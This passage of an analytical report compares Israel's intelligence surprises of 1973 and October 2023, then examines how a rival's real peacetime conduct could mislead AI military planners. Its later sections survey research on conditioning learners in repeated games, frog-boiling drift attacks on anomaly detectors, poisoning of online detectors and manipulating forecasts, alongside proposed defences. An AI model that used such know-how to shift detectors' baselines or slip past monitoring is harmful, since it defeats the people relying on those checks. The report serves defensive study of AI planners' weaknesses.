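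Most of this did not last. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry have analysts today, but Aman still has the largest research unit and leads the yearly discussion of the national estimate. Zvi Zamir, who had headed the Mossad in 1973, blamed Aman's resistance and the politics of 1974. Two senior ministers did not want Prime Minister Rabin to have so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel. In 2004 a parliamentary team proposed that the Mossad take over political intelligence, but that did not happen either. On Gaza, however, Aman came to share the analysis with Shin Bet, the domestic security service.

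Aman also set up a small department to argue against its own estimates. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, describes how it works. Its officers criticise the division's papers and write their own, including papers on dangerous changes that nobody expects. They send these directly to the director of Aman and to the main decision-makers. An analyst who disagrees with his department may also write a "different opinion" memo, and his superiors are not supposed to hold it against him. These channels gave officers a way round a superior like the one who kept a lieutenant's warning out of the command's report in 1973.

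Lists of warning signs were meant to make it harder for analysts to explain a sign away when it appeared, because they would have agreed in advance on what an enemy would do before an attack. Aman keeps its lists secret, so outsiders can't check how well they worked before 2023. But one sign that Israel relied on in Gaza is now public. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) describes a Shin Bet operation, years in the making, that planted Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Members of the Nukhba, Hamas's assault force, used the cards, so if many cards came on at once, the force might be assembling.

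### What Israel believed about Hamas

Israel's political leaders thought that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza above everything else and would not risk losing it in a war. Roll traces this belief to the leadership that had governed almost continuously since 2009. The belief was also useful to that leadership, which could say there was little point in negotiating with any Palestinian leader as long as a hostile Hamas held Gaza. The army's internal review, partly published in February 2025, found that Aman shared the belief. Aman thought that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, wanted quiet. Aman's chiefs said so publicly in the months before the attack, so Sinwar, like Sadat's staff in 1973, could learn the Israeli estimate from the news.

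The army also doubted that Hamas could mount a large invasion. *Instructions Given by Yahya al-Sinwar for the October 7, 2023 Attack*, by Shiri, Iserovich and Karo, summarises the army's finding that commanders had too much confidence in the border barrier and thought intelligence and firepower would be enough to stop a mass demonstration or a limited raid.

The belief that Hamas was afraid of Israel was harder to refute than the Concept. In 1973 an analyst could at least watch for the arrival of long-range bombers, but no weapons delivery would have shown that Hamas had stopped being afraid. Every quiet month looked like more evidence that it was still afraid.

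### The plan and the drills

Israel had a Hamas plan for the October 7 attack more than a year beforehand, according to *The New York Times*. The Week's summary of that reporting, *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7*, describes a document of roughly 40 pages that circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, who code-named it "Jericho Wall" and dismissed it as an aspiration that Hamas could not carry out. Michael Milshtein, a former Aman officer, says in a Hebrew essay for Ynet (2026) that the plan had arrived several years before the attack.

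The officials who thought such a plan too ambitious were partly right. In August 2022 Sinwar wrote his own version, which Israeli troops later found in Gaza. Shiri and Iserovich report in *Yahya Sinwar’s Plan for the Invasion of Israel* that he wanted 10,000 trained men to seize 221 communities, along with cities and army bases. On 7 October 2023, according to the army's investigations, about 3,700 fighters from Hamas and other organisations crossed in three waves. They could not hold southern Israel, but they broke the fence in 114 places, and the army did not regain control of the border until that night. Israeli analysts had likewise judged TAHRIR 41 by its unrealistic final goal.

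At least one person in Aman saw that the plan had become more than an idea. A sergeant known as "V" in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to the intelligence chief of the army's Gaza Division and other senior officers that Hamas's training showed "an operative, practiced plan". The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, quotes the email in its report on warning. The senior officers received this warning, unlike the one Siman-Tov's superior withheld in 1973, but they did not change their estimate.

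The devil's advocate department, which existed to challenge such estimates, also disagreed with this one. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* repeats a Channel 12 report that the department's head gave four warnings in the last three weeks that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two went in writing to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

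Israel also received an odd message from Sinwar himself. Sufian Abu Zaida, a former Palestinian minister who carried messages between the two sides, says that on 14 September Sinwar dictated a warning of an "earthquake" and insisted that it reach Israel word for word (Halabi, 2026, *Sinwar’s note 22 days before Oct. 7 revealed*). Israeli officials questioned Abu Zaida urgently the next morning. They decided that the message concerned the kidnapping of Elizabeth Tsurkov, an Israeli researcher whom a militia was holding in Iraq, according to i24NEWS's *How Sinwar's secret message before October 7 was misread by Israeli intelligence* (2026).

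### The night of 6 October 2023

At least five unusual signs reached Aman and Southern Command that night. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, list them from the military investigation:

- Dozens of the SIM cards came on across Gaza.
- Rocket units made unusual movements.
- Anti-tank forces changed their positions.
- Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously.
- Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander, went into an underground emergency shelter.

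Officers found a separate explanation for each sign, as Aman had done in October 1973.

Another army inquiry, quoted by Ilnai, makes the reasoning look a little better. It found that officers thought Hamas had raised its alert level, either for an exercise or because it feared an Israeli operation. The second explanation fits all five signs, since a commander who expects an air strike goes to his shelter and puts his rocket and anti-tank units on alert. So looking at the signs together might not have been enough. But Israeli commanders knew what they were planning. If they had no operation under way, Hamas had to be badly mistaken about them, and somebody should have asked why. The Soviet evacuation of 1973 had raised the same problem.

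The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, took his first call at 03:20. His bureau chief told him that every intelligence official thought Hamas was in its normal routine. Halevi wrote, "Do not think this is nothing", and listed what worried him most. The list included an attack from the sea at Zikim beach and an infiltration through a tunnel the army already knew about, but not a mass invasion. On a conference call at 03:30, Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, told him that Aman and Shin Bet both considered an attack in the next few hours very unlikely, "almost zero".

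Halevi approved one more drone for the Gaza Division and asked for troops at the beach and the tunnel. "If something happens, it will happen in the morning," he said. Finkelman found that an infantry squad already reinforced the beach every morning, so he sent no one else there, though the division commander got a small naval boat. No troops had gone to the tunnel when the attack began at 06:29.

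Most of the orders that night were to avoid visible preparations, because the generals feared these would show Hamas that Israel was watching the SIM cards, or would start a fight by accident. At 03:30 the head of the operations division called a senior air force officer, told him about the signs, and asked him to do nothing conspicuous. The officer went back to sleep until the sirens woke him.

In 1973 Zeira had kept the telephone taps in Egypt switched off to protect them. The Agranat Commission criticised him for it, and wrote that "the existence of the sources is not an end in itself". Yet Ilnai could find no doctrine written since then on when the army should risk a source. In 2023 the source was working and had given its warning, but the generals hardly reacted, in order to protect it. They weighed the loss of the source, along with the usual expense of moving troops, against raising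 an alarm. One former officer doubts that protecting the source was Halevi's main motive, and thinks he used source security to keep control over his subordinates.

Even a better source among the ordinary fighters might not have revealed the plan, because Sinwar had written that none of them should know its overall purpose. According to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024), the lower ranks of the Nukhba kept to their usual routine until orders reached them at about 4 a.m., during prayers in the mosques. An intelligence colonel told Finkelman that night that he could see the other side was more alert, "but I don't understand why".

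### Did Hamas condition Israel on purpose?

Hamas tried to deceive Israel, and the evidence for this is better than any available for Egypt. Historians still have no prewar orders that give deception as the reason for most of Egypt's measures, but some such orders from Hamas exist.

The Jerusalem Post describes a Hamas document of 13 September 2022 on building a deception plan for a surprise attack. It proposed calling up the Nukhba repeatedly and in different ways, so that Israel would "lose the ability to identify the moment of the attack". It also recommended more frequent drills in which forces moved to and from the border, and more visits there by senior commanders. Three weeks earlier, Sinwar had written that his forces should move about intensively for weeks before the attack, especially at the planned breach points, so that Israel would take the movement for routine. Egypt conditioned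 Israel in the same way with its convoys and reservists, but here the planners state their purpose.

Hamas may have weakened Israel's best warning sign in this way. Bergman and Robovitz (2026), in an investigation for Ynet, report that about 100 of the SIM cards came on at Yom Kippur in 2022, three weeks after the date of the deception document, and no attack followed. Israel's caution about exposing the cards implies that it thought Hamas did not know about them. But Hamas could have weakened the sign without knowing about the cards, because each call-up would switch them on, and after enough call-ups a sudden activation would no longer mean much.

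Assabeel (2026), a Jordanian newspaper summarising a report by Amos Harel in *Haaretz*, puts the number of "false alarms" before the attack at 13. By the rule of succession, the chance that the next alarm is real after 13 harmless ones is about 6.7 per cent. That figure depends on an accurate count, and the rule ignores everything else Israel knew. Still, false alarms alone could not have brought the estimate down to "almost zero", so most of that confidence must have come, as in 1973, from what Israel already believed about its enemy.

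Hamas's restraint was deliberate too, at least in the last year. It had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, although this made it look weak. Bergman and Robovitz quote the minutes of a meeting on 8 January 2023 where Hamas's small military council agreed to put off "the small clashes" until the big one. Aman did not have these minutes at the time, and without them it could not tell from Hamas's behaviour whether Hamas feared Israel or was saving its strength.

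The claim that Hamas was deceiving Israel becomes less convincing the further back it dates the deception. Bergman and Robovitz date the plan to 2016, but in May 2021 Hamas fought an eleven-day war with Israel, which a movement pretending to be deterred would have avoided. Shiri and colleagues say that Hamas's leaders began planning the invasion only after that war. Sinwar may have later used ideas written down in 2016, but that would not mean every quiet month since then was part of a scheme.

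Work permits and economic relief are harder to judge. The Israeli news site Walla (2026) reports on a study of captured documents, which concludes that Hamas pretended to prefer an economic arrangement. After the attack, Hamas officials boasted that they had convinced Israel they only wanted a better economy. The 2022 document also calls for economic deception. But Hamas governed some two million people, many of them poor, and jobs in Israel brought in money whether or not Hamas was planning a war. Hamas could have both wanted the permits and used them as cover.

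Some of the later claims look like hindsight. Maariv (2026) reports a suggestion that Abu Zaida's secret channel was part of the deception, because Abu Zaida had a meeting arranged for 8 October. That would explain the meeting, but not why Sinwar used the same channel three weeks earlier to announce an earthquake. If Sinwar was trying to look deterred, he had little reason to send that message. He may have been pressing for a prisoner exchange.

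The documents are limited as evidence because Israeli soldiers captured them, the army decided which to release, and former senior Israeli intelligence officials run the institute that published most of them. A brilliant enemy deception makes Aman's mistake easier to forgive and makes Hamas look clever. Unpublished documents may fit the deception theory less well, though none of this suggests that the published ones are false.

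### The two surprises compared

| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Two states with regular armies | A movement that ruled a small territory |
| Israel's belief | Egypt would wait for deep-strike air power | Hamas feared losing Gaza and wanted quiet |
| What the attacker intended | A small war within its means | An invasion far beyond its means |
| First line of defence | The canal, the forts and the regular army | A fence, sensors and a small garrison |
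| Who made the estimate | Aman alone | Aman and Shin Bet |
| Secret technical source | Telephone taps, switched off | SIM cards, working |
| Warning that named the day | Marwan's, the night before | None |
| Response before the attack | Full alert of the regular army, then a late call-up | A drone, a boat and a few local orders |

Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023 both attacked when Israel thought they would not, but for opposite reasons. Sadat reduced his aim to one his army could achieve. Sinwar kept an enormous aim and accepted the consequences. In the plan of August 2022, he considered that Israel might respond with a nuclear bomb, and called the campaign "a battle of life or death". In 1973 Israel did not allow for the possibility that Egypt would settle for less, and in 2023 it did not allow for the possibility that Hamas would risk everything it had, including the rule over Gaza that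 Israel had expected to restrain it.

Israel was less prepared in 2023 than in 1973, when its leaders at least argued in the last days before the war about whether an attack was coming. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, points out that in 2023 the attack itself was a surprise, along with its size, its location and the enemy who carried it out. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph tells him that many people in Aman saw the danger in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Agreement was not complete, since Unit 8200 and the devil's advocate gave warnings. But Roll finds no senior figure who argued against the estimate for months, as some had in 1973, so a general who wanted to doubt it had no equivalent of Elazar or Zamir to support him.

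Reliance on technology made this worse. Hamas broke through the barrier with explosives and bulldozers and, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and security, disabled the surveillance equipment with cheap drones. Aman had also let its knowledge of Arabic and Arab culture decline. Milshtein's Hebrew essay quotes a retired general, Roni Numa, who was amazed that serious people had considered replacing radio listeners with speech-to-text software. Israel had also given Gaza a low priority. In May 2023 Southern Command's intelligence officer complained that Unit 8200 was collecting too little there, and nobody closed the gap. So Israel depended on sensors and listening equipment for warning, but aimed too little of it at Gaza and had fewer people who could interpret what it picked up.

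### Does an appointed dissenter help?

Experiments give a devil's advocate only modest support. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey had groups of managers and employees choose what information to read before a decision. Groups tend to pick articles that support what they already prefer, and members who really disagreed reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people who faced a sincere minority view came up with more and better ideas than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate. Listeners can discount an objection more easily when they know it is the speaker's job to make it.

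The evidence for structured methods is not strong either. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations and checks every piece of evidence against each one. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom used the method, though some skipped steps. They found mixed evidence that it reduced the habit of favouring one's first idea, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent.

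None of these experiments recreates the conditions in an intelligence service that has held the same belief for years, so they can't show what would have happened in 2023. Supporters of structured methods often rely on single cases instead. Brookings recommends keeping an alternative concept in reserve, and gives the example of Aharon Yariv, Aman's director in 1967. He had thought Egypt was too busy with a war in Yemen to fight Israel, but changed his mind within days when Egyptian forces moved. Yariv was right to change his mind, but one success doesn't show how often the method works.

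### Did the reforms fail, or did Israel fail to use them?

The October 2023 attack shows that the reforms were not enough, but it is much weaker evidence that they were useless, partly because several were never really carried out. At the time, no independent adviser confronted the prime minister with a separate estimate, Aman had not handed political analysis to anyone else, and Halevi had no rule for when to risk a source. The reforms may also have prevented other surprises, since an enemy who gives up an attack because Israel has noticed it leaves little trace.

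Sharing the work between agencies worked badly when it was tested over Gaza. Shin Bet and Aman agreed that an attack was very unlikely, and Shin Bet was the main agency warning against a miscalculation that might start a fight. Shin Bet's own review, published in part in March 2025, found that it had misread the signs and had too few sources in Gaza. This weakens the idea that Aman's monopoly caused the failure of 1973. A second agency is a check only if it has different information or starts from a different belief, and on Gaza both agencies had the same belief and the same blind spots.

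According to the published account, the devil's advocate department did its job by sending four warnings in three weeks, and its readers ignored them. How seriously they should have taken the warnings depends on how often the department sent similar ones in quiet months, because a department that exists to disagree will sometimes be right, as would anyone who predicted war every day. If it rarely sent them, the four warnings should have sharply raised the generals' estimate of the risk. There is no public count, and it is not clear that the generals had one either.

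There is also no full official account of the failure, and the government has not set up a state commission like Agranat's. An expert panel that reviewed 25 of the army's own investigations rejected five of them, Israel Hayom reported in November 2025. In a letter reported in Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*, many serving reservists from Aman complain that their superiors still silence dissent. This is an allegation, but some of the reservists are lieutenant-colonels who know the organisation from inside.

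Some Israeli officers have given up on improving intelligence estimates. Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel whom Roll discusses, wants an army that can defeat an attack even when the warning fails. Roll thinks it is too early to abandon strategic intelligence, but agrees that Israel will have to rely on it less. The Agranat Commission held that Elazar should have prepared for what the enemy could do. That standard would have helped in 1973, because Aman had counted the guns and tanks correctly. It would have helped much less in 2023, because the army also thought that Hamas was incapable of a large invasion.

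## How could peacetime conduct shape what an AI planner expects?

An AI planner is a system that assesses an opponent's intentions and recommends military moves to a command. A rival could mislead it without giving it any false data. The rival would only have to behave in peacetime so that an accurate record pointed to the wrong conclusion, as Egypt did with its exercises. Researchers have produced this effect in simple games, where a learner that takes its opponent's past moves at face value can lose heavily. Those experiments did not involve language models or military planners, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that such systems could be misled in the same way.

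### Real conduct and forged data

Suppose satellite images show 300 vehicles carrying bridges to a river every October and leaving a week later. If someone altered the images, or the vehicles were inflatable dummies, the record is false, and the defender can expose it with another sensor or a better camera. If the vehicles really came and went, every check will confirm the record, and the defender's mistake is to conclude from it that they will leave again next October.

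In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which an AI system learns. Experiments on poisoning usually use forged data, so they can show how a misleading pattern affects a system once the pattern is in its data, but not whether a rival could put it there by conduct alone. Real conduct takes more time and money than forgery, and it is limited to what the rival's army can actually do. But the rival does not have to break into anything, because the defender collects the data with its own satellites and its own analysts vouch for it.

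Egypt combined real conduct with concealment. A system that only counted Egyptian convoys would have counted them accurately but missed the bridging equipment they left behind.

### Four routes

Peacetime conduct could shape an AI planner's expectations most directly through its training data. Suppose developers train a system on 200 troop concentrations along a border, one of which led to war. With nothing else to go on, a well-trained system will put the chance of war at about one in 200. It will also give little weight to bridges or extra guns if these appeared at most of the harmless exercises. Aman's analysts had learned much the same from five years of TAHRIR exercises. This can happen even with a system that stops learning before anyone uses it, as long as the exercises took place before its training ended. A rival would have to start years ahead, without knowing which systems would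 learn from its behaviour, but it could also benefit from exercises it had held only to train its troops.

An anomaly detector reports whatever differs too much from a baseline, and many detectors keep updating that baseline because the world changes. Suppose one raises an alert when an exercise is more than 20 per cent bigger than the previous year's, and the exercises grow by 15 per cent a year. By the sixth exercise they have doubled in size without an alert. A detector that compared every exercise with the first would raise an alert at the third and every later one, and its users would soon stop paying attention. Shazly's account of exercises that grew more elaborate every year describes this kind of drift. A detector would miss the drift only if it kept updating its baseline or its operators reset the baseline from time to time.

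A rival's peacetime conduct can influence a language model through the past reports it receives. Some systems search an archive for cases like the present one and add them to the text the model receives, a method called retrieval. Each exercise the rival holds adds to that archive, even if the model itself does not change. In October 1973, a search for Egyptian crossing exercises would have returned the earlier TAHRIR exercises, all of them harmless. A search for invasions that began as exercises would have returned Czechoslovakia in 1968, but somebody would have had to suspect an attack to run that search. Shalev picked a precedent in a similar way when he reminded Meir on 3 October that Aman had been right in May.

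People can also change the planner themselves, even if it learns nothing on its own. After several expensive false alarms, a command may raise the probability the planner requires before giving a warning, or developers may tune it on a record in which nearly every alarm was false. The new setting stays until somebody changes it back. The Blue-White alert may have raised Zeira's own threshold for warning in a similar way in 1973.

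### Games in which every move is real

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying conditioning itself. In its model, two players repeat the same game many times, and neither hides or forges a move. One player, the learner, counts how often the other has made each move and chooses whatever would have done best against that record. This rule is sensible if the other player picks its moves at random with fixed odds.

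One of their games is much like a surprise attack. The deceiver can go left, go right or strike. The learner can guard the left, guard the right or rest. It gains a point for guarding the side the deceiver chooses and loses a point for guarding the other side. If it rests, it gains a tiny amount when the deceiver goes left or right, but loses a very large amount, B, when the deceiver strikes. A strike against a learner on guard achieves nothing.

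The deceiver goes right in the first round and left in the second. Over those two rounds, guarding either side would have earned the learner nothing in total, while resting would have earned a little. So the learner rests in the third round, the deceiver strikes, and the learner loses B. The learner had recorded the two harmless moves correctly but mistakenly treated them as a random sample.

If the deceiver had to announce its odds of striking in advance and keep to them, it would gain almost nothing, because the learner would rest only if those odds were very small. Ahmadi and colleagues call the difference between the two results the deception bonus. It has no upper limit in this game because B can be any size.

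In another of their games, where the bonus is zero, the learner has one move that is best whatever the other player does, so the record doesn't affect its choice. Few military defences offer such a move, but the less a defence depends on an estimate of what the rival will do, the less the rival gains by shaping that estimate.

In random games, 500 for each setting, the average bonus was much larger when one player's gain was always the other's loss than when both could sometimes gain. In the purely competitive games, it also grew with the number of available moves. A military standoff lies somewhere between these two kinds of game, because both sides usually want to avoid some outcomes.

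The deceiver in the paper knows exactly how the learner chooses, an advantage no government has. The paper also proves that finding even a roughly optimal series of moves is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. That is limited comfort to a defender, because Egypt needed only a series of exercises that was good enough. According to earlier work cited in the paper, some learning rules leave the deceiver no bonus. The danger therefore depends on how a system learns, which its designers can partly choose.

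A learner can be deceived even if it uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models a defender that uses this rule and has too few guards for its targets. The defender does not know which of several types of attacker it faces, and each type values the targets differently. It watches which targets the attacker chooses, revises the probability of each type and reassigns its guards. An attacker can mislead the defender by giving up some reward early on to choose a target that another type would prefer.

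They compared two assumptions the defender could make, using 220 random games of three rounds, with five targets and two types of attacker. The defender lost heavily if it assumed that the attacker always took the best target available at the time. If it allowed for deception, its loss and the attacker's gain both shrank drastically. The defender used Bayes' rule in both cases, so the improvement came from a better assumption about how the attacker chose. Likewise, an estimator facing repeated exercises reaches opposite conclusions depending on whether it allows for an opponent with a plan.

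The attackers in these games deceived most often when the defender began unsure which type of attacker it faced. If the defender began nearly certain, a few misleading moves could hardly change its mind, so they were seldom worth what the attacker gave up to make them. This gives some support to the view that Egypt's planted stories added little in 1973, when Aman was already so sure of its estimate. Attackers also deceived less when the defender had almost enough guards for every target. In one very simple setting, with two targets and one guard, Nguyen and colleagues proved that an attacker can do as well without deceiving.

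### Keeping up a pretence

An attacker may also do well by never dropping its pretence. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a defender with one guard and two targets, A and B, that it values equally. The attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. If the defender learns these values, it guards A three-quarters of the time and B the rest of the time, and the attacker earns 0.75 on average. If the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender divides the guard's time equally. The attacker then earns 1.5 on average by attacking A, and the defender's average loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

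They proved that in this kind of game the attacker can always do best by steering the defender towards the cautious plan it would have chosen if it had known nothing about the attacker, so the defender gains nothing from its learning. Their remedy is for the defender to depart slightly from the plan based on that learning. If it guards B 49 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent, the attacker can keep up its pretence only by attacking B, which earns it about 0.5. It would have earned 0.75 by behaving honestly, so it no longer gains from pretending.

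This idea is useful to a defender because it replaces passive watching with a test that burdens a pretender. It is harder to apply to exercises, because the model leaves out the moment when the attacker drops the pretence. A government planning a surprise attack accepts the expense of its exercises for the sake of that moment.

Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, let the deceiver change course as often as it likes. An agent moves around a grid with three possible goals. An observer sees every step and occasionally changes its guess to a goal the agent has just approached. The agent gains 10 points for each step it spends at its true goal while the guess is wrong, and loses 10 while the guess is right. If it goes straight to its true goal and stays there, its average score falls towards a loss of 10 a step. The best deceptive policy gains about 3.9 a step. Under that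 policy, the agent stays at its true goal until the observer guesses correctly, moves towards another goal until the observer guesses that one, and then returns.

The agent earned much less when the rules barred it from entering either false goal, but it did about as well as before when they barred only one. A deceiver seems to need at least one innocent alternative that it can actually carry out, and a military exercise gives an army one. Ornik and Topcu say that their observer is easy to trick because it has no memory of falling for the same routine before. Israeli analysts could remember earlier Egyptian exercises, but none had yet turned into a war, so they had no experience of being fooled by one.

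Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* that a learner can still estimate an opponent's preferences approximately if a small enough share of its data is misleading. The permitted share is tiny. If each target has five observable features and the least likely target has a 10 per cent chance of attack, the opponent may falsify only one case in 2,000, even with favourable data, for the estimate to stay within about 30 per cent. Egypt staged the whole series of exercises, so no guarantee of this kind would have covered Israel.

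### Slow drift in detectors and forecasts

Researchers have tested slow drift on more realistic systems, but mostly with false data. They often call it frog-boiling, after the popular story that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues tried it in 2009 on a network whose computers estimate the delays between them by giving each machine a position on a virtual map. A filter rejected any reported position that differed too much from earlier ones, so the attackers increased the error in their reports a little at a time.

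Without attackers, the delay estimates were typically off by 11 per cent. When attackers controlled 5 per cent of the machines, the error rose to 28 per cent after two hours and 57 per cent after fourteen. A cruder attack, in which twice as many machines reported random positions, produced an error of just over 20 per cent even with no filter.

A detector that keeps learning from new data is easier to poison when the attacker supplies more of that data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits for attacks on one type of these detectors. An attacker under no constraints can poison it effectively, but the defender can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult if the attacker controls only part of the traffic or must keep false alarms below a limit. Attackers on a computer network often supply only a small share of the traffic, but an army supplies the entire record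 of its own exercises, so an opposing AI planner that learns from that record is closer to the case where the attacker is unconstrained.

A detector that keeps learning can still be hard to mislead. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested detectors that monitor the sensors of an industrial plant and retrain on recent readings, excluding any that caused an alert. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and could send it false readings. It could hide a few types and sizes of attack, but it failed to hide any of the ten attacks they tried with data from a real plant. This is probably because a plant's readings depend on one another, so hiding a change in one reading causes a change in another. Preparations for war also leave connected traces, in fuel, soldiers' leave and radio traffic as well as tanks, and a planner that followed all of them would be harder to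 mislead. But a full rehearsal such as TAHRIR 41 leaves most of the same traces as an attack.

A detector can also miss a change when its picture of normal is fixed. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained simulated walking robots and a separate model that predicted each robot's next sensor readings, then stopped the model from learning further. Hong added an error to the readings that either grew steadily or rose and fell in a cycle, and measured when detectors flagged that the predictions had begun to fail. Steady drift below a sharp threshold rate passed as ordinary variation, while faster drift set off the detectors quickly. No detector flagged the cyclical error at any of the 16 strengths tested.

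This finding may not apply to an exercise held every autumn, because the comparison between steady and cyclical errors was uneven. The steady error kept growing for 700 steps, while the cyclical one never exceeded its set strength. At the top setting, though, the cyclical error was still larger than some steady drifts that the more sensitive detectors caught, so the finding may still partly hold. Detectors can also fail by being too slow. Hong found that a one-legged robot fell over about 25 steps after a moderate drift began, before any detector had enough data to react.

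A small change in a forecast may be enough to reverse a decision based on it. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) gives the example of a company that should buy an advertisement on a web page only if it expects more than about 105 visits. The forecast is about 80 until an insider generates extra visits during the last 20 of 500 periods, which raises it above 105. In a second example, an attacker gradually lowers a supermarket's sales figures over three weeks, and its best weekend order falls from 136 units to 116.

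The changes did not set off the monitor that each business used to check whether new data still fitted the model. In the supermarket example, the monitor did detect a version of the attack that kept the total change as small as possible, because that version lacked the gradual decline that the model could adapt to. In both examples, the attacker knew everything about the system. The sales figures were forged, but the web visits come close to real conduct because the connections took place, although nobody was reading the page.

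Dey, Velay and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*, set out a dilemma for Airbus, the aerospace company. A detector must keep learning to stay up to date, but this exposes it to frog-boiling, in which an attacker gradually shifts what it treats as normal. They propose that a human analyst judge each alert and that the system keep old, normal data for rebuilding its model. Keeping that data would help against drift, because a defender could compare this year's exercise with one from five years ago.

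Their design would also be dangerous against a rival like Egypt because it drops a new alert, without showing it to the analyst, if the alert closely resembles earlier false alarms. That saves work on a computer network, but a rival who had staged enough harmless look-alikes could suppress the warning of the real attack. The analyst is also a safeguard only if he does not share the mistake. Aman's analysts would have marked the alerts of September 1973 as false, and those labels would have trained the detector to follow the Concept.

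### How far the evidence reaches

| Work | System tested | Was its record accurate? | Did it keep updating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Player that counts past moves | Yes | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Defender using Bayes' rule | Yes | Yes |
| Gan and colleagues | Defender learning an attacker's values | Yes | Until it settled on a plan |
| Ornik and Topcu | Observer guessing a goal | Yes | Yes |
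| Chan-Tin and colleagues | Filter in a computer network | No | Yes |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | Detector in an industrial plant | No | Yes |
| Naveiro | Forecasts of visits and sales | Visits yes, sales no | Yes |
| Hong | Prediction model for simulated robots | No | No |

The experiments in which deceivers used only real moves were small artificial games, and nearly all the tests on more realistic systems used false data. None of this work tests a language model that reads precedents, or a command that raises its threshold after false alarms. The evidence for those two routes comes from how people behaved in 1973 and 2023. The SIM cards in Gaza were a technical warning system that Hamas may have conditioned, but officers interpreted the signal.

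### Would a good forecaster be fooled?

AI systems are now generally good forecasters. In 2026 the best bots roughly tied professional forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people and programs assign probabilities to future events.

An overall result like this cannot show how the bots would do against a rival who shapes the record. Testing that requires questions whose outcome is decided by someone who gains if forecasters are wrong and who can change their behaviour for months beforehand. Questions about inflation, weather or football results do not qualify. A question about whether one country will attack another may qualify, because the attacker wants to mislead the other government and could also mislead a bot that relies on the same public record. Such questions are probably a small minority, and few of them end in an attack.

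Even a large set of them could make the wrong forecaster look better. Imagine 100 exercises, one of which is cover for an attack. One bot gives a 1 per cent chance of war every time. Another gives 50 per cent for eleven exercises, including the real attack, and 1 per cent for the rest. A common way to score forecasts is by their average squared error, where lower is better. The first bot scores 0.0099 and the second 0.0276, so the bot that missed the war looks almost three times as good. But with the earlier example's losses of 1 for mobilising and 20 for a surprise, a country that followed the first bot would lose 20, while one that followed the second would mobilise eleven times and lose 11. Developers who tuned a planner to improve its average score would move it towards the first bot.

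A war game would be a better test. One team would play the rival, behave harmlessly for as many rounds as it liked, and score points for catching the planner unprepared. The organisers could run the game twice, warning the planner only in the second run that the rival might be choosing its moves to mislead. In the games of Nguyen and colleagues, a defender that allowed for such deception lost far less. The war game could measure whether a language model would use the warning well or would simply recommend mobilising for every exercise.

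## Where does the comparison with 1973 hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison with 1973 holds best for the governments that receive an estimate. They still find alerts expensive and still trust an assessor who was right last time. The comparison is weaker for the assessor. In 1973, Aman alone judged Egypt's intentions for the Israeli government, and Israeli leaders repeated Aman's view in newspaper interviews. The American military in 2026 uses several AI systems, mostly to help it fight, and no government has publicly given an AI planner the job of judging whether an enemy is about to attack.

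### How militaries use AI in 2026

The best-known system is the American system Maven. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about it, told the Carnegie Endowment how it grew from a project for identifying objects in drone footage into a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in. During the war with Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that it helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

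Other uses are closer to office work. During the war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, had technical specialists sit with its operators and build dozens of prototype apps, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) describes how Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI systems to support military decisions.

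These systems mostly help a command carry out decisions its government has already made. An AI planner would be used earlier, when the government wants to know whether the divisions across the border are training or preparing to attack. But the two jobs can overlap. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that commanders keep their formal authority while algorithms increasingly determine what they see and which options look feasible. If a system labels a troop concentration an "exercise", it has influenced the decision whether to mobilise, even if nobody asked it about war.

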